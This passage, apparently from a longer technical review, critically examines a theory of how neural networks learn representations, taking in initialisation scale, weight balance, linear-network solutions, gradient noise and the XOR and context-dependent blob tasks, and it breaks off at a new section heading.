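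Three matching curves are less evidence than they seem, because the outputs here are single numbers. In that case w is just dy² − dy, so it adds nothing to the curve for ‖dy‖² except the sign of dy. The conserved quantity from the derivation also ties ‖dy‖² to ‖dh‖². When the initial weights are small, it keeps dy proportional to ‖dh‖² for nearly all of training, and the equations reduce to

d(dy)/dt = (‖Δx‖/√(τ_h τ_y)) dy (Δy − dy).

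This is logistic growth, the S-shaped curve of a population that grows exponentially until it nears a limit. The ratio of the two constants sets the proportion between dy and ‖dh‖², and their product sets the speed. The fit therefore tests whether the output gap and the squared distance stay in proportion and whether they rise along a logistic curve, neither of which is guaranteed in a 20-layer network.

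Many systems of equations produce smooth curves, and two free constants might be enough to make any of them fit. To check this, Van Rossem and Saxe altered the equations in four ways and refitted each version to the default network. The original equations had a fit error of 0.92. The error rose to 15.35 when they doubled the rate of change of ‖dy‖², to 16.61 when they replaced w with w² in the equation for ‖dh‖², to 2.99 when they reversed a sign in the equation for w, and to 5.64 when they deleted the encoder's contribution from the equation for ‖dy‖².

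So adjusting two constants can't make just any equations fit, but these four alternatives were easy to beat. Because w² is never negative, the second version only lets the representations move closer together, whereas fitting these targets requires them to move apart. The other three break the relation between w and dy that holds by definition, so no network could follow them exactly. A harder test would compare the theory with a consistent alternative, such as one in which slopes change at a rate that depends on their own size, as in the cube example of the previous section.

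### Predicting distances for new pairs

Van Rossem and Saxe's second experiment is a stronger test, because they fixed the constants in advance. For each architecture, they fitted the effective learning rates in 50 training runs with Δx = 0.5 and Δy = 1 and averaged them. They then trained 25 more networks on other pairs, with input gaps between 0.5 and 1.5 and target gaps between 0 and 1. The final distances were similar to those the formula predicted.

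With small initial weights, the squared distance in the formula is proportional to Δx times Δy, and the fitted constants set only the multiplier. The experiment therefore tests whether this proportionality holds with the same multiplier for different pairs. However, each network was trained on only one pair, so the results don't show that a single network has the same effective learning rates for all the pairs in a larger dataset.

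Van Rossem and Saxe also discarded runs that did not converge. This is reasonable because the formula describes the end of training, but if the failures were concentrated at particular gaps, the comparison covers a narrower range than the full grid of 25.

### Why the loss has a plateau

When the initial weights are small, the loss falls briefly, then stays nearly flat for a long time before dropping again. In the theory, the encoder's slopes change at a rate proportional to the decoder's slopes, and vice versa, so when both are small, both change slowly. The average output does not depend on these slopes, so the network quickly learns to output 1.1, the mean of the two targets, for both inputs. The loss then stays near ⅛‖Δy‖² = 0.125 until the two predictions separate.

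Larger initial weights remove the plateau. If both squared gains are multiplied by a large number G, the initial ‖dy‖² becomes G² times as large, and the target gap is negligible beside it. The equations become those for two points with equal targets, whose solution decays smoothly, and everything happens about G times as fast. For most of this time, the network is removing a large random difference between its two outputs, which produces a large gradient from the first step.

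Van Rossem and Saxe saw this change in the default network when they raised the gain. At the highest gain, 1.4, the theory no longer matched the network. They attribute the mismatch to the representations starting too far apart for the linear approximation to hold.

### What "small" means in a deep network

The gains in this experiment ran only from 0.9 to 1.4, which seems too narrow a range to take a network from a long plateau to the breakdown of the theory. The reason it is enough is depth. Van Rossem and Saxe used Xavier initialisation, which draws each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation

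gain × √(2/(inputs to the layer + outputs from the layer)).

Between two layers of 500 units, a gain of 1.0 gives weights of about 0.045. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) calculated how such weights scale a signal. ReLU discards half of the squared signal on average, so each layer multiplies the squared signal by gain²/2. A gain of √2 keeps the signal the same size, while a gain of 1.0 halves its square at every layer. Leaky ReLU with a small slope behaves almost the same way.

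The distance between these two data points shrinks by the same factor as their hidden vectors. All the constant terms start at zero, and −0.5 is half of −1, so with ReLU or leaky ReLU the hidden vector for −0.5 is exactly half of the one for −1 in every layer. The table shows how the squared distance changes over ten layers of 500 units.

| Gain | Van Rossem and Saxe's label | Share of squared distance left after ten layers |
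|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | low | 0.0001 |
| 1.0 | default | 0.001 |
| 1.1 | intermediate | 0.007 |
| 1.3 | high | 0.19 |
| 1.4 | very high | 0.82 |

The weights at the top of the range are 1.6 times as large as those at the bottom, but the squared distance they leave is nearly 7,000 times as large. "Small initial weights" therefore means weights that shrink distances a great deal over many layers, even though no single layer shrinks them much. The shallow network has only two hidden layers to shrink distances, so it needed a much lower gain of 0.35.

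The "very high" setting is quite ordinary. PyTorch's *torch.nn.init* (2019), the reference page for the software that van Rossem and Saxe used, lists a recommended gain of √2, or about 1.41, for ReLU. So for a 20-layer network of this kind, the theory works at weights somewhat below the recommended value and fails at about that value.

Smaller initial weights can delay or prevent learning in deep networks. He and colleagues compared their initialisation with Xavier at a gain of 1.0, which starts with smaller weights, on image classifiers. With 22 layers both versions learned, but the Xavier version began to improve later. With 30 layers the Xavier version did not learn, because its gradients had shrunk to almost nothing. With 14 layers the two reached nearly the same error, 33.90% and 33.82%, so the slower start did no clear harm where training succeeded.

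Shrinking every layer's initial weights mildly also has different effects from starting every layer close to zero. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) derives how long the first plateau lasts in networks with smooth activation functions when r of the layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at ordinary size. With two small layers, the time grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. With three or more, it grows as 1/ε^(r−2), so for 20 small layers, halving ε would make the plateau about 260,000 times as long. The two-point theory with fixed constants always predicts logarithmic growth, because halving both gains adds the same amount of time whatever their previous values. If every layer of a deep network started near zero, τ_h and τ_y would have to change with the initial scale, and probably during training as well. The good fits were at gains around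 1.0, so they are not evidence about that case.

### Which layers the theory describes

Van Rossem and Saxe also fitted the theory to each hidden layer of the default network, and it was accurate only in the second half of the network. They explain this by the same shrinkage. If each layer multiplies the squared distance between the two points by some G below 1, the squared distance after n layers is proportional to Gⁿ, so the points are close enough for a linear approximation only by the time they reach the later layers.

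This explanation is incomplete, because at the start of training the linear approximation is exact in every layer, at any gain. The two hidden vectors are proportional, so every unit is on the same side of zero for both inputs and the decoder has the same slope at both representations. The approximation can fail only after training has changed the weights and constant terms enough for some units to respond differently to the two inputs. Van Rossem and Saxe's separate check on pairs of MNIST digits is consistent with this. After training, the linear term dominated for pairs with nearby representations and became less dominant as the distance between them grew. This trend was absent at initialisation but visible after one epoch.

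Rotation, which the theory rules out, may matter just as much. In an early layer, dh starts out long and training adds a component nearly perpendicular to it, so dh turns as it grows. In a late layer, dh starts so short that the added component is soon much larger than the initial dh, and the direction hardly changes after that. This would also explain why the fit gets worse at large gains.

The fitted constants also vary with depth. A gradient step changes a map more if the map contains more weights, so moving the split to a later layer should speed up the encoder and slow down the decoder. Van Rossem and Saxe found this pattern in the second half of the network. In earlier layers, the decoder's fitted rate seemed to rise with depth, but the theory fits those layers badly, so their constants mean little. According to the formula, the same two points end training further apart when τ_y/τ_h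 is larger, so later layers should separate them more.

The distance formula may work best at the halfway layer, which van Rossem and Saxe used for all the other tests. In a deep linear network whose layers all start very close to zero, gradient flow conserves the difference in squared size between neighbouring layers, so they all end with about the same gain. Rawal and DeWeese show that this holds approximately for smooth nonlinear networks too, during the first escape from the plateau. The whole network must have a gain of Δy/Δx, so an encoder with half the layers has a gain of (Δy/Δx)^½, and the squared distance is Δx times Δy, as in the formula. An encoder with three quarters of the layers has a gain of (Δy/Δx)^¾, and the squared distance becomes Δx^½ Δy^(3/2). Doubling the target gap then multiplies the squared distance by 2.8 instead of 2, and constants fitted to one pair would give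 wrong predictions for another. This error would not show up in the test on new pairs, which used only the halfway layer.

### Adam

Van Rossem and Saxe found that the theory fits poorly when the default network is trained with Adam. The fit is worst early in training, which is not surprising. The plateau exists because small gradients produce small steps, but Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight with tiny gradients can still move at a normal speed.

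In *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) analysed sign descent, a simpler relative of Adam in which every weight moves at the same speed and the gradient determines only the direction. They studied linear networks in which each unit connects only to its counterpart in the next layer, and proved that sign descent escapes from near-zero weights faster than gradient flow. For example, if two equal weights start at 0.001 and their product should be 1, gradient flow has to multiply them by e about seven times, and it takes longer if they start smaller. Sign descent raises them at a constant speed, so starting at 0.0001 instead barely changes the time needed.

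Jacobs and colleagues did not test the two-point theory, but their result is a plausible explanation for the early mismatch. It also matters in practice because, as they note, Adam and its variants routinely do better than plain gradient descent at fine-tuning existing models. Judging by van Rossem and Saxe's toy tasks, the optimiser seems to affect the final arrangement of representations less than it affects the path towards it.

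### How much universality the experiments show

For each design, Van Rossem and Saxe chose a gain that produced rich learning and a learning rate that gave a smooth loss curve and let training finish within 6,000 epochs. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.7 and the learning rates from 0.00045 to 0.01. They found that each design has a setting at which the theory fits, which is a weaker result than finding that the designs behave similarly at a common setting.

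The choice of learning rate matters little. As long as the steps are small, it only changes the speed of training, which τ_h and τ_y absorb equally. The choice of gain matters more, because it selects the conditions in which the theory should work. But using the same gain everywhere would not be fairer, since the same gain has different effects in different designs. Near zero, Swish has a slope of ½ and tanh a slope of 1, so Swish with a gain of 1.7 shrinks small signals by the same factor per layer as tanh with a gain of 0.85. Skip connections carry signals past the layers that would otherwise shrink them, which is presumably why the network with skip connections needed a gain of 0.1.

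Van Rossem and Saxe also did not tune all the designs to the same amount of shrinkage. By the same arithmetic, ten layers of the ELU network keep about a third of the squared distance, compared with a thousandth in the default network, and the theory fitted both. This makes it less likely that the good fits came from careful selection of the gain.

The agreement is in the form of the dynamics, but the final distances can still differ between designs because they depend on the fitted ratio τ_y/τ_h. The range of designs is also limited and includes no transformers or recurrent networks.

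The theory's good fit for the linear network raises a different doubt about the role of expressivity. A linear network can compute only linear functions, however many layers it has, so it is not expressive in the sense of the universal approximation theorems. The theory still fits because two points require only a straight line. These experiments support the theory as a description of how two points interact during training, but they cannot show that expressivity makes different networks behave alike.

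## Linear networks: the same function with different representations

The two-point equations are those of a two-layer linear network, which has no nonlinear activation function. Apart from constant terms, it computes

ŷ = W₂W₁x,

where W₁ is the encoder's weight matrix, W₂ is the decoder's and h = W₁x is the representation. Van Rossem and Saxe use the equations as an approximation for two nearby points. In an actual linear network, the slopes are the weights themselves, so the linear approximation is exact at any distance and for any number of inputs. Linear networks can therefore show how pairs of points behave as part of a larger dataset, and when small initial weights are enough to produce a structured representation.

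### One equation for each mode

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the training of such networks in 2014, and *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) extended the solution to a wider range of starting weights. Both solutions are simplest for whitened inputs, whose components are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. Gradient flow then depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs an input direction with an output direction, and its strength s is the factor by which the target stretches that input direction.

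The 2014 solution assumes a task-aligned start, in which every mode has a hidden direction of its own. Gradient flow preserves this arrangement, so the modes never interfere. If the encoder multiplies a mode by a and the decoder multiplies it by b, the network reproduces that mode with strength u = ab, and

τ da/dt = b(s − u)

τ db/dt = a(s − u).

If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into τ du/dt = 2u(s − u). The solution is

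u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u(0)),

which is the same S-shaped curve that the output gap follows in the two-point theory. A mode that starts small reaches half its final strength at time (τ/2s) ln(s/u(0) − 1). The network therefore learns strong modes first, and the initial scale has only a logarithmic effect on the timing.

For example, suppose the inputs are the four corners of a square, (±1, ±1), and the target for (x₁, x₂) is (4x₁, x₂). These inputs are already white, and the task has two modes, with strengths 4 and 1. With τ = 1 and both modes starting at u = 0.001, the strong mode is half learned at t = 1.04 and the weak one at t = 3.45. At t = 2, the strong mode has reached 3.998 and the weak one 0.05. The four hidden vectors form a rectangle about 4 units long and 0.46 wide, so the network separates the inputs clearly by x₁ but barely by x₂. By the end of training, the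 rectangle is 4 by 2.

We can compare this rectangle with the two-point formula, which for small weights and equal learning rates gives a squared distance of ‖Δx‖‖Δy‖. Two corners that differ only in x₁ are 2 apart in the input and 8 apart in the target, so the formula correctly gives 16. It also gives the correct value, 4, for corners that differ only in x₂. For opposite corners it gives 23.3, but the actual value is 20.

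The formula fails for opposite corners because their difference involves both modes. The network separates them first along the strong mode's hidden direction and later along the weak mode's, so dh rotates during training, which the two-point theory rules out. In a balanced two-layer linear network, the formula can only overestimate such distances, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The error here is modest but would be larger for pairs that differ in modes of very unequal strength.

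### Why balance matters as well as scale

Now suppose that a and b start unequal. Gradient flow conserves λ = b² − a², and the equation for a mode becomes

τ du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²) (s − u).

When λ is zero, this is the S-shaped curve. When |λ| is much larger than s, the square root is nearly constant, and every mode approaches its target exponentially at the same rate. In the example with λ = 100, both modes are half learned after about 0.007 units of time. There is no plateau, and the strong and weak modes learn at almost the same speed, even if the network's initial output is tiny.

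The imbalance also determines the final representation. Since ab must end at s, the encoder's squared gain for a mode ends at

a² = √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2.

The table applies this to the four corners. The inputs form a 2 by 2 square and the targets an 8 by 2 rectangle.

| Imbalance λ | Larger weights | Final hidden rectangle | Ratio of sides | Sum of all squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | neither | 4 by 2 | 2.0 | 10 |
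| 100 | decoder | 0.80 by 0.20 | 4.0 | 200 |
| −100 | encoder | 20.02 by 20.00 | 1.0 | 200 |

All three networks compute exactly the same outputs. With a heavy encoder, the hidden layer copies the shape of the inputs, and the decoder performs all the task-specific transformation. With a heavy decoder, the hidden layer takes the shape of the targets. The balanced network's hidden layer has a shape halfway between the two.

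Dominé and colleagues find that the neural tangent kernel barely changes at large λ of either sign, because the larger layer dominates it and hardly moves. The smaller layer still learns the task's structure. When the decoder is the larger layer, the hidden layer can therefore be structured even though the network is "lazy" in the sense that its kernel is nearly constant.

The conserved difference is also what lies behind A_high, the term through which the random start affects the two-point formula. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, studied a linear network with one hidden unit, f(x) = a w·x, and a separate learning rate for each layer. (Their a is the outgoing weight and w the vector of incoming weights.) Gradient flow conserves

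δ = η_w a² − η_a ‖w‖².

If we set η_w = 1/τ_h and η_a = 1/τ_y and take two inputs that differ along w, then

A_high = −τ_y ‖Δx‖² δ.

This identity follows directly from the two definitions, although it appears in neither paper. A balanced start has δ = 0, so A_high = 0 however large the weights are. For wider two-layer networks, the conserved quantity is the matrix W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ when the learning rates are equal. Dominé and colleagues prove that if this matrix starts at zero, the network reaches the task-specific representation at any overall scale.

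Small weights are therefore sufficient but not necessary, as in the two-point theory. When Dominé and colleagues initialized both layers with large Gaussian weights, which are rarely balanced, the final representations had no visible task structure.

How small the initial weights must be also depends on the task. The formula for a² shows that an imbalance has little effect on a mode only if |λ| is well below 2s. With λ = −1, a mode of strength 4 ends with a squared encoder gain of 4.5, close to the balanced value of 4, but a mode of strength 0.1 ends with 1.01, ten times its balanced value. The same network can therefore represent the main distinctions in its data in a structured way and the weak ones in an essentially random way.

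The effect of an imbalance also depends on the network's shape. Kunin and colleagues show that, when units are initialised independently, a linear network that narrows from input to output becomes lazy when its decoder is heavy, and one that widens becomes lazy when its encoder is heavy. The opposite imbalance leads to a delayed rich phase. The network first fits as much as it can with almost fixed features, but this fit is incomplete, and the features then slowly change.

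The rule that balance gives the fastest feature learning does not carry over to nonlinear networks. Kunin and colleagues trained wide ReLU networks to imitate a narrow one from small initial weights. The wide network's units aligned closely with the narrow network's units when the outgoing weights were larger than the incoming ones, but not when the incoming weights were larger. This makes sense because a small change to a short incoming vector can change its direction a lot, and that direction determines which inputs activate a ReLU unit, whereas linear units don't switch on and off. The lowest test loss also came from small initial weights that were larger in the output layer, so exact balance is not a general recipe for good representations.

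### How much the function leaves undetermined

The analysis so far covers the solutions that gradient flow reaches from particular starting weights. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) characterises every solution of a two-layer linear network, regardless of training method. The simplest way to get a different solution is to multiply the encoder W₁ by any invertible matrix Q and the decoder W₂ by its inverse. The output stays the same, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁, but Q can stretch or shear the hidden vectors. In the four-corner example, it could turn the rectangle into any parallelogram with nonzero area. Solutions can differ even more when the inputs contain directions irrelevant to the task.

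Braun and colleagues illustrated this with a task in which a network learns the positions of items in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly and make the items' hidden vectors, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. The similarities between those vectors are highly structured, but the structure is unrelated to the hierarchy.

Most of this freedom disappears if the weights or activations must also be small. Among all the weights that fit the data, those with the smallest total squared size all give the same similarities between hidden vectors, so their representations can differ only by a rotation or reflection. In the four-corner task, this solution is the 4 by 2 rectangle, with a total squared size of 10. Minimising the squared size of the hidden activations and the decoder weights also gives unique similarities. The two criteria give the same geometry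 for whitened inputs but can give different ones otherwise. In the hierarchy task, the smallest activations gave similarities that followed only the hierarchy, whereas the smallest weights gave a mixture of the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs.

Braun and colleagues took random walks through the sets of solutions and tested how well a linear fit could predict one network's hidden vectors from another's. The quality of the fit depended more on the type of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. Unconstrained representations predicted others well even when the functions differed, because they retained input directions that the task did not need. Correlations between the two networks' similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably when either representation was unconstrained, but stayed fixed when both had minimum norm. So a high score on either measure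 is weak evidence that two networks compute the same function, and a low score does not show that their functions differ.

### What different kinds of noise select

Networks may so often have task-related representations because these have practical advantages. Braun and colleagues considered this possibility, starting with generalisation. They proved that the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset include ones with almost arbitrary hidden geometry, because test error depends only on the function the network computes.

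For the same reason, robustness to input noise does not explain why networks learn similar representations. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to each input number raises the expected loss by ½σ²‖W₂W₁‖², where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. This favours functions that amplify their inputs less, but the increase is the same for any two hidden layers that implement the same function.

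Noise in the weights is different because it acts on each layer separately. An error in a decoder weight changes the output more when the hidden activations are large, and an error in an encoder weight changes it more when the decoder weights are large. Braun and colleagues proved that, if the noise variances are scaled suitably, only solutions with the smallest activations and decoder weights minimise the expected loss. In the four-corner task, adding noise of variance σ² to every weight raises the expected loss by about 10σ² in the balanced network and 200σ² in either unbalanced one, ignoring a much smaller term that is the same for all three.

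Braun and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in nonlinear networks. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST from eight sets of small random weights, then altered the hidden layers without changing the function. They rescaled units, duplicated them (halving the outgoing weights) or added units with no effect on the output. With almost no noise in the weights, these alterations did not increase the test error. With more noise, the test error of all the altered networks rose faster than that of the originals, although the duplicates averaged out some of the noise. In a separate demonstration, they rearranged the hidden activations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants while keeping the predicted class of every training image.

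These results show that a structured representation is useful when weights are unreliable, as they may be in a brain. But ordinary training does not add noise to the weights, so the results do not show that this advantage causes artificial networks to learn such a representation. The cause has to be in the training process. It could be small initial weights, for example, or a penalty on large weights.

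### Gradient noise as a cause of agreement

A third candidate is the noise in stochastic gradient descent itself. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, start from the fact that training with finite steps on random batches does not follow gradient flow on the loss exactly. To a first approximation, it follows gradient flow on the loss plus a small penalty,

(η/4) ⟨‖g‖²⟩,

where g is the gradient on a batch and the angle brackets denote an average over batches. Among weights that fit the data equally well, the penalty favours those with smaller gradients.

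For example, suppose a network with one hidden unit has output abx, and its target is sx plus random noise. At the best fit, ab = s, but the noise leaves an error ε on each example. The gradient with respect to a is then proportional to εbx, and the gradient with respect to b is proportional to εax. The sum of their squares is proportional to a² + b², which, with ab fixed at s, is smallest when a and b have equal size. Gradient noise therefore drives the network towards balance from any starting weights. In the four-corner task with independent, equal noise in the two targets, the same calculation again gives the 4 by 2 rectangle.

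Ziyin and colleagues prove a much more general result for two deep linear networks of possibly different widths and depths. Each network sits between fixed invertible matrices, which stand in for other parts of a larger model, and each may see the inputs through a different invertible transformation. Under the conditions of the theorem, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other, up to a rotation and an overall scale. The main conditions are:

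- the targets are a linear function of the inputs plus noise that is independent of the inputs;
- the hidden layers are wide enough to represent that function;
- there is no weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights;
- the weights are at the global minimum of the loss with the gradient penalty, in the limit of a vanishing learning rate.

The last condition and gradient flow both assume a vanishing learning rate, but they differ in the order of the limits, as Ziyin and Chuang (2025) explain in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. If the learning rate vanishes first, the penalty disappears, the difference between layers is conserved and the random start affects the result permanently. If training runs to its end first, even a tiny penalty has time to erase the effect of the start. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that results based on conservation laws, which would include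 the role of A_high, hold only in the "toy setting" of an infinitesimal learning rate. But their theorem describes the minimum and not the time needed to reach it, so a real training run could stop while the random start still matters.

The condition about noise in the targets is at least as important. If a network fits every training example exactly, all its gradients are zero and so is the penalty, whatever the representation. Gradient noise can still act earlier in training, but the theorem does not cover that. The theorem therefore does not apply to Van Rossem and Saxe's two-point experiments, which have no noise in the targets.

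Weight decay prevents perfect alignment in this theory, even though it removed the influence of the random initial weights in Shi and colleagues' linear autoencoder. The two results are compatible. Weight decay makes every layer contribute equally to the network's overall transformation, so two networks of the same design trained on the same inputs end with the same geometry. But that geometry depends on the layer, the depth and how the inputs are presented. With four layers and weak weight decay, the hidden rectangles in the four-corner task have side ratios of 1.4, 2.0 and 2.8 in successive layers. Gradient noise gives a ratio of 2.0 in all three.

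Starting every layer of a deep linear network close to zero has the same effect, so corresponding layers of equally deep networks align but different layers do not. The universality in Ziyin and colleagues' theorem is therefore stronger than what small initial weights provide. However, Ziyin and Chuang show that transforming the targets changes the learned geometry, even if the transformation loses no information, and that features unique to one network's inputs can also break the alignment.

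To test the theorem, Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks on MNIST, with 128 units in each hidden layer. They trained one network on the ordinary images and the other on images multiplied by a random matrix. After five epochs, they compared the dot products between hidden vectors on test images. They report that every pair of layers became perfectly aligned, in both linear and tanh networks, and that the hidden layers were far less aligned with the inputs than with one another.

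This agreement is impressive, but it is not clear evidence that gradient noise was the cause. The networks were trained with Adam, whereas the theorem assumes a single learning rate for all weights, and the experiment did not compare different initial scales. In further tests on artificial data, strong weight decay destroyed the alignment, while batch size made no difference. The theory predicts both results, the second because batch size changes the strength of the penalty but not the location of its minimum. Still, an experiment in which more noise produced faster alignment would be more convincing.

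### Fractured representations

Some networks trained by gradient descent do not appear to have orderly representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) compares networks that produce the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so one can draw any hidden unit's behaviour as an image. One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose which pictures to "breed". The others learned by gradient descent to reproduce the finished pictures.

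The evolved and trained networks produced nearly the same outputs, but their hidden units were very different. In the evolved networks, units tended to correspond to meaningful parts or symmetries of the picture, and changing a single weight could open a skull's mouth, for instance. The trained networks had what Kumar and colleagues call fractured entangled representations. They split what should be one feature across several unrelated units and mixed features that should be independent, so changing a weight usually distorted the picture.

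Braun and colleagues' results make such a difference unsurprising, since the function alone does not determine the hidden layer. It is less clear whether the difference counts against van Rossem and Saxe. The main comparison was between two ways of finding weights, not between large and small initial weights, so it does not establish that the trained networks met the theory's condition of small initial weights. The evidence also concerns individual units and weights, and the two-point theory makes no prediction about those. A test would have to train the same networks from several initial weight scales and compare the distances between their hidden vectors as well as the pictures their units produce.

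## XOR and moving blobs: which distinctions a network discards

According to the two-point theory, a network that starts from small weights should represent two inputs differently if their targets differ and almost identically if their targets agree. Van Rossem and Saxe tested this on two toy tasks with more than two data points. The first has only four inputs, few enough to work out exactly which networks can do what the theory predicts.

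### XOR

XOR (exclusive or) is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The dataset is (0,0) → 0, (1,0) → 1, (0,1) → 1 and (1,1) → 0. Inputs with the same target are at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the 1s from the 0s, and a linear network cannot learn the task.

For small initial weights, the final-distance formula gives a squared distance of √(τ_y/τ_h) ‖Δx‖ ‖Δy‖. The table shows this distance for all six pairs when the effective learning rates are equal. The last column gives an example of what a network with one hidden layer can do, which is explained below.

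| Pair | ‖Δx‖ | ‖Δy‖ | Predicted squared distance | One-hidden-layer example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (1,1) | √2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | √2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (0,0) and (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) and (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) and (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) and (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four inputs should therefore end up at just two places in the hidden layer, one for each target.

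Van Rossem and Saxe compared this prediction with the middle layer of their default 20-layer network. They reused the effective learning rates from the two-point experiments, so they fitted nothing to the XOR results. Both same-target pairs merged, as predicted, with a gain of 0.7, at which ten layers shrink a squared signal to about a millionth of its size. Neither pair merged with a gain of 2.0, at which ten layers enlarge a squared signal a thousandfold or more.

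Van Rossem and Saxe then trained a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units, which they call two-layer because it has two layers of weights. Even with a small initial gain of 0.0015 and 40,000 epochs of training instead of 1,000, only one of the two pairs merged. They attribute this to a lack of expressivity.

### Why one hidden layer cannot merge both pairs

Each hidden unit computes σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where σ is leaky ReLU. Leaky ReLU gives different outputs for different sums, so two inputs can have the same hidden representation only if their sums are equal at every unit.

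- Merging (1,0) with (0,1) requires w₁ + b = w₂ + b, so w₁ = w₂.
- Merging (0,0) with (1,1) requires b = w₁ + w₂ + b, so w₁ + w₂ = 0.

Both conditions hold only if w₁ = w₂ = 0. Every unit then has the same activation for all four inputs, so their representations are identical and the best the network can do is output ½ every time.

Near-mergers are impossible too. For any unit, the sums for (1,0) and (0,1) have the same average as the sums for (0,0) and (1,1). Because σ never decreases, its value at that average lies between the unit's two activations for the first pair, and also between its two activations for the second. The two ranges overlap, so a unit cannot move the pairs far apart without also spreading out the points within them. Combining all the units gives

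‖h(1,0) − h(0,0)‖ ≤ ‖h(1,0) − h(0,1)‖ + ‖h(0,0) − h(1,1)‖,

and the same bound holds for the other three pairs with different targets. The theory predicts 1 on the left and 0 on the right.

This version of the argument also covers ReLU and tanh, and it holds for any number of units and any training method. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) found the same limit in experiments. On the full XOR task, the hidden layer's geometry matched the targets poorly whichever activation function the network used. An activation function that both falls and rises would avoid the limit, because a single unit computing |x₁ − x₂| gives the two inputs in each pair the same output.

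One hidden layer can still solve XOR by merging one pair of inputs. In the table's example, two ReLU units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero for (0,0) and (1,1), while (1,0) activates the first and (0,1) the second. Their sum is the correct output. If a second hidden layer computes this sum, (1,0) and (0,1) merge there too, and all six distances match the prediction. Two hidden layers are therefore enough in principle. Van Rossem and Saxe tried only networks with one and 20 hidden layers, so their results don't show how much depth gradient descent needs to find such a solution.

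The expressivity condition in Van Rossem and Saxe's theory requires an encoder that is flexible on its own, and adding units to a single layer does not provide that. The universal approximation theorems hold for a network with one wide hidden layer only if it uses both layers of weights, and splitting the network at the hidden layer leaves the encoder with just one.

A network's random start can affect which pair of inputs it merges. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR. Of the 296 that reached almost zero loss, 140 merged the two inputs with target 0 and 156 merged the two with target 1. The similarities between hidden vectors in one group were nearly uncorrelated with those in the other, even though all the networks had the same design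 and training data.

This is a clear failure of universality, but it doesn't directly test the prediction for small initial weights, because these networks started from ordinary weights. Without changing a network's function, Theiss and colleagues could even give it nearly the same similarities as a network from the other family. They used the same kinds of alteration that Braun and colleagues had made to their MNIST networks.

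### Blobs in networks and in brains

The second task comes from *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022). Each input was a 5 × 5 pixel image of a blurred spot, or blob, in one of five horizontal and five vertical positions. Two extra inputs indicated which of two contexts applied. In one context the target depended only on the blob's horizontal position, and in the other only on its vertical position.

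Flesch and colleagues trained 30 networks at each initial weight scale, each with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units. The hidden layer kept the full grid of positions in both contexts when the initial weights were large, but small initial weights led it to squash each grid along the irrelevant direction, leaving two strips at right angles to each other.

The right angle came from how these networks used ReLU. With small initial weights, up to about 60% of the hidden units responded in only one context, because one context signal pushed their summed inputs above zero and the other pushed them below it. Each context therefore had its own group of active units, which received mainly the relevant position. When Flesch and colleagues silenced these specialised units, accuracy fell to about 70%. Silencing the units that responded in both contexts did not reduce accuracy.

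Networks with small initial weights handled noisy inputs better, but those with large weights learned up to ten times faster. Starting small can therefore make training slower overall. This is consistent with van Rossem and Saxe's suggestion that learning structure is the fastest way to fit the data, because they compare different ways of fitting it from the same small initial weights.

The experiment also changed the balance between encoder and decoder along with the overall scale, because Flesch and colleagues varied only the initial size of the weights into the hidden layer and always started the outgoing weights at an ordinary size. In linear networks, that balance affects the final representation as much as scale does.

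They then looked for the same pattern in people. Thirty-two volunteers learned which trees to plant in two virtual gardens. Success depended on a tree's leafiness in one garden and its number of branches in the other. Training raised their accuracy from 64% to 88%, and brain scans during the final test gave usable data for 31 of them.

In parts of the frontal and parietal cortex, activity patterns resembled the hidden layers of the small-weight networks. They were spread out along the relevant feature and compressed along the irrelevant one, and the patterns for the two gardens were at right angles to each other. In early visual cortex, the garden made little difference, and each feature could be decoded even when it was irrelevant. Volunteers with a clearer frontal and parietal pattern tended to be less influenced by the irrelevant feature in their judgements.

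This similarity is weak evidence that small starting weights are the cause. Flesch and colleagues caution that they varied the initial weight scale to produce different geometries in a network, not to model how brain connections begin. Penalizing large weights produced the same geometry in networks that started with large weights. One measure also conflicted with the small-weight explanation. The frontal and parietal patterns needed 15 to 19 dimensions to account for 95% of their variation, compared with nine in early visual cortex, whereas small-weight networks needed fewer dimensions than large-weight networks. However, two dimensions were enough to recover the right-angled pattern.

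### The same task in a deeper network

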